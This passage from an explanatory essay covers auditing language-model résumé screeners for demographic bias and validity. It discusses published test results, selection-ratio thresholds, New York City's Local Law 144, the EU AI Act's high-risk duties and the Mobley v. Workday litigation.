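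It should also repeat the audit whenever the provider changes the model. Facchini found that one model's preferences shifted while its dated name stayed the same, so a shorter check every few months would be sensible even when the model appears unchanged.

### What the employer can reuse

The employer can reuse some existing work in the new audit. Researchers have already checked which names people associate with each group, and published flip rates help in planning the sample. If an earlier study found a bias in the same model on a similar decision, the employer can test for that bias first.

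An earlier result can replace a new test only if the model version, answer format, language and share of applicants advanced are all nearly the same in the new use. Neither a test of summaries nor a BBQ score qualifies.

Because of the cost, a company with fifty uses for a model is unlikely to run fifty audits like this, and a business that hires twice a year won't run one. The main expense is the test cases. Collecting 6,880 answers would cost only about $31 if a prompt and résumé come to 1,500 tokens and the model costs $3 per million tokens.

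Yashwant and colleagues argue that handmade audits cannot keep up with how often companies retrain their systems. They have language models write neutral résumés first and add the demographic details in a separate step, to avoid changing the applicant's qualifications by accident. If a language model also ranks the résumés, they recommend using one from a different family, since a model may favour its own writing. Generating the résumés this way should reduce the cost of an audit considerably, although someone still has to check them.

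Employers could also share tests. An industry body could audit each new model on a few common formats, such as scoring, shortlisting and ranking, and employers could use the results as a first screen. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious bias on an employer's task, and the shared test catches half of them while wrongly failing 10% of the others. Of the 18 models that fail, 10 (56%) have the bias, so failing is a good reason to consider a different model. Of the 82 that pass, 10 still have it, so passing only lowers the risk from 20% to 12%.

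A shared screen will miss problems specific to one employer, such as a bias that appears only with that employer's prompt, only in French, or only when its software lists applicants alphabetically. It also becomes less informative if developers train their models on similar examples. A shared screen is probably enough for a tool that books meetings, but I think an employer should also do its own test of a tool that affects who gets a job.

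### Whether the screener picks the better applicant

A program that chose applicants at random would have no callback gap, but it would be useless for screening. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two applicants is better qualified.

The researchers collected 186 job advertisements and, for each one, had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. Nine models compared pairs of résumés and could answer that neither applicant was better. For a separate fairness test, the researchers used equally qualified applicants, so "neither" was the right answer.

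The table shows results for software engineering jobs. The last two columns use real résumés from an online forum, edited in the same way.

| Model | Picked the better applicant, invented résumés | Picked the better applicant, real résumés | Declined to choose between equals, real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 92% |
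| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 98% |

Llama 3.3 70B has the best fairness score of these five models in the last column because it declined to choose in most cases, even when one applicant was clearly better. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between picking the better applicant and declining to choose between equals was only about 0.24 on the invented résumés, so an employer needs to test both.

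The models ranked in a fairly similar order on invented and real résumés when picking the better applicant, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 (calculated from the published scores). But their scores were 9 points lower on average on the real résumés. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. Castleman and colleagues found an average standard deviation of about 4% across three prompts.

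Small differences between applicants were much harder to detect. When the invented résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 55%. For most models, over 80% of the errors were failures to choose, and in the rest the model picked the weaker applicant. Failures to choose are tolerable if a recruiter reviews the undecided cases, but not if the software rejects them.

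These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test is also easier than real hiring, because the better applicant has everything the other has and more. The test can't show whether the chosen applicants would be good at the job.

### How severe and how likely

Once the employer has results, it has to describe the risk to whoever approves the tool. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, argue that this description must cover both the severity of a harm and the uncertainty about it. They reviewed 21 metrics from research on fairness in hiring and found that 20 measured only severity. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 included no estimate of uncertainty.

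Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the model GritLM ranked equally qualified applicants for many jobs. They calculated the selection ratio between White men and Black men among the top 50 applicants for each job. The ratio averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.04 to 1, and it was below 0.8 in 55% of cases. When they replaced 0.8 with 0.67, a threshold they based on statistical significance, the share of cases that counted as discriminatory fell to 21%.

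The rankings were identical, so the choice of threshold alone changed the apparent risk by more than half. An employer should fix its threshold in advance and report the spread across jobs, since an acceptable average can hide severe disparities in some jobs.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's law

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the procedure may have a discriminatory effect, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The ratio was 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues'. Only the first is below the threshold, although both experiments found discrimination.

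The rule also concerns real applicants, whose qualifications differ. A name-swap audit would not detect a low selection ratio caused by a model that ignores names but favors degrees from universities that few members of one group attended.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion by producing a score, classification or recommendation. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results, including selection ratios. The city's 2023 rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, which can come from several employers, but may use test data if there aren't enough records.

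The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the tool picks good applicants. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills also notes that the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

A test of summaries would not satisfy this law for a shortlisting tool, because a summary contains no score or selection to compare. An audit of scores can satisfy it but reveal little about the employer's actual shortlist. For tools that produce scores, the rules require a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. In the earlier bell-curve example, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations gave a ratio of 0.92 at the median and 0.77 when the employer interviewed only the top 1%. The employer could publish the 0.92 and comply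 with the law, even though the ratio for the people it chose to interview was 0.77.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models and for the companies that build or use "high-risk" systems. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI must document its model and give information to the companies that build on it. The developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. These duties do not include testing the model on every customer's hiring process.

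Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses. The "provider" of a recruitment system, usually the company that develops and sells it, must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. The "deployer", usually the employer, must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system works. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an employer takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes a third party's system for a high-risk use. This could happen when an employer uses a general chatbot to shortlist applicants.

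The legal duties can therefore change with the task even if the model stays the same. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) class a tool that ranks or shortlists job candidates as high-risk, but exempt one that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the classification depends on whether the output materially influences who advances, even if a person formally makes the decision.

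A summarising tool might or might not qualify for an exemption. One that copies out the applicant's jobs and degrees resembles the database, but one that ends with a verdict on their suitability may well influence who gets an interview. A provider that claims an exemption must record its reasons and explain why the system does not profile people, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

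The high-risk duties do not apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. The amendment also made it easier to use personal data for some kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help employers that want to compare selection rates among real applicants.

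The law requires testing that suits the system's intended purpose, so a good result on summaries would be weak support for a ranking tool. The provider could still use that result as background, along with the developer's benchmarks.

### The Workday case

American employers can also face discrimination claims over a tool that applies the same rules to every applicant. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, explains that the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have met its needs. Evidence that a screener picks better applicants could therefore matter in court,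 but it would have to concern the disputed practice, so showing that a model writes accurate summaries would do little to justify its rankings.

The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, even though Workday doesn't employ the applicants.

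On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment law to go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers, and found it sufficient at this stage that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its software from California. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not sought permission to add it. Lin did not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

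In an earlier ruling, on 29 May, a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its internal bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce applicant data that belonged to its customers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to a vendor's bias tests before signing a contract. Without that access, an employer that relies on a vendor's assurance may be unable to find out which task the vendor tested.

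The plaintiffs want to sue as a group, so the court now has to consider whether it can judge results for different tools and employers together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to break up that group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also opposes the broader classes the plaintiffs have proposed, partly because the case involves three different features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses its own settings.

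If the features differ as much as Workday says, a bias test that finds no problem with one would also be a poor defence of the other two. The court will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.
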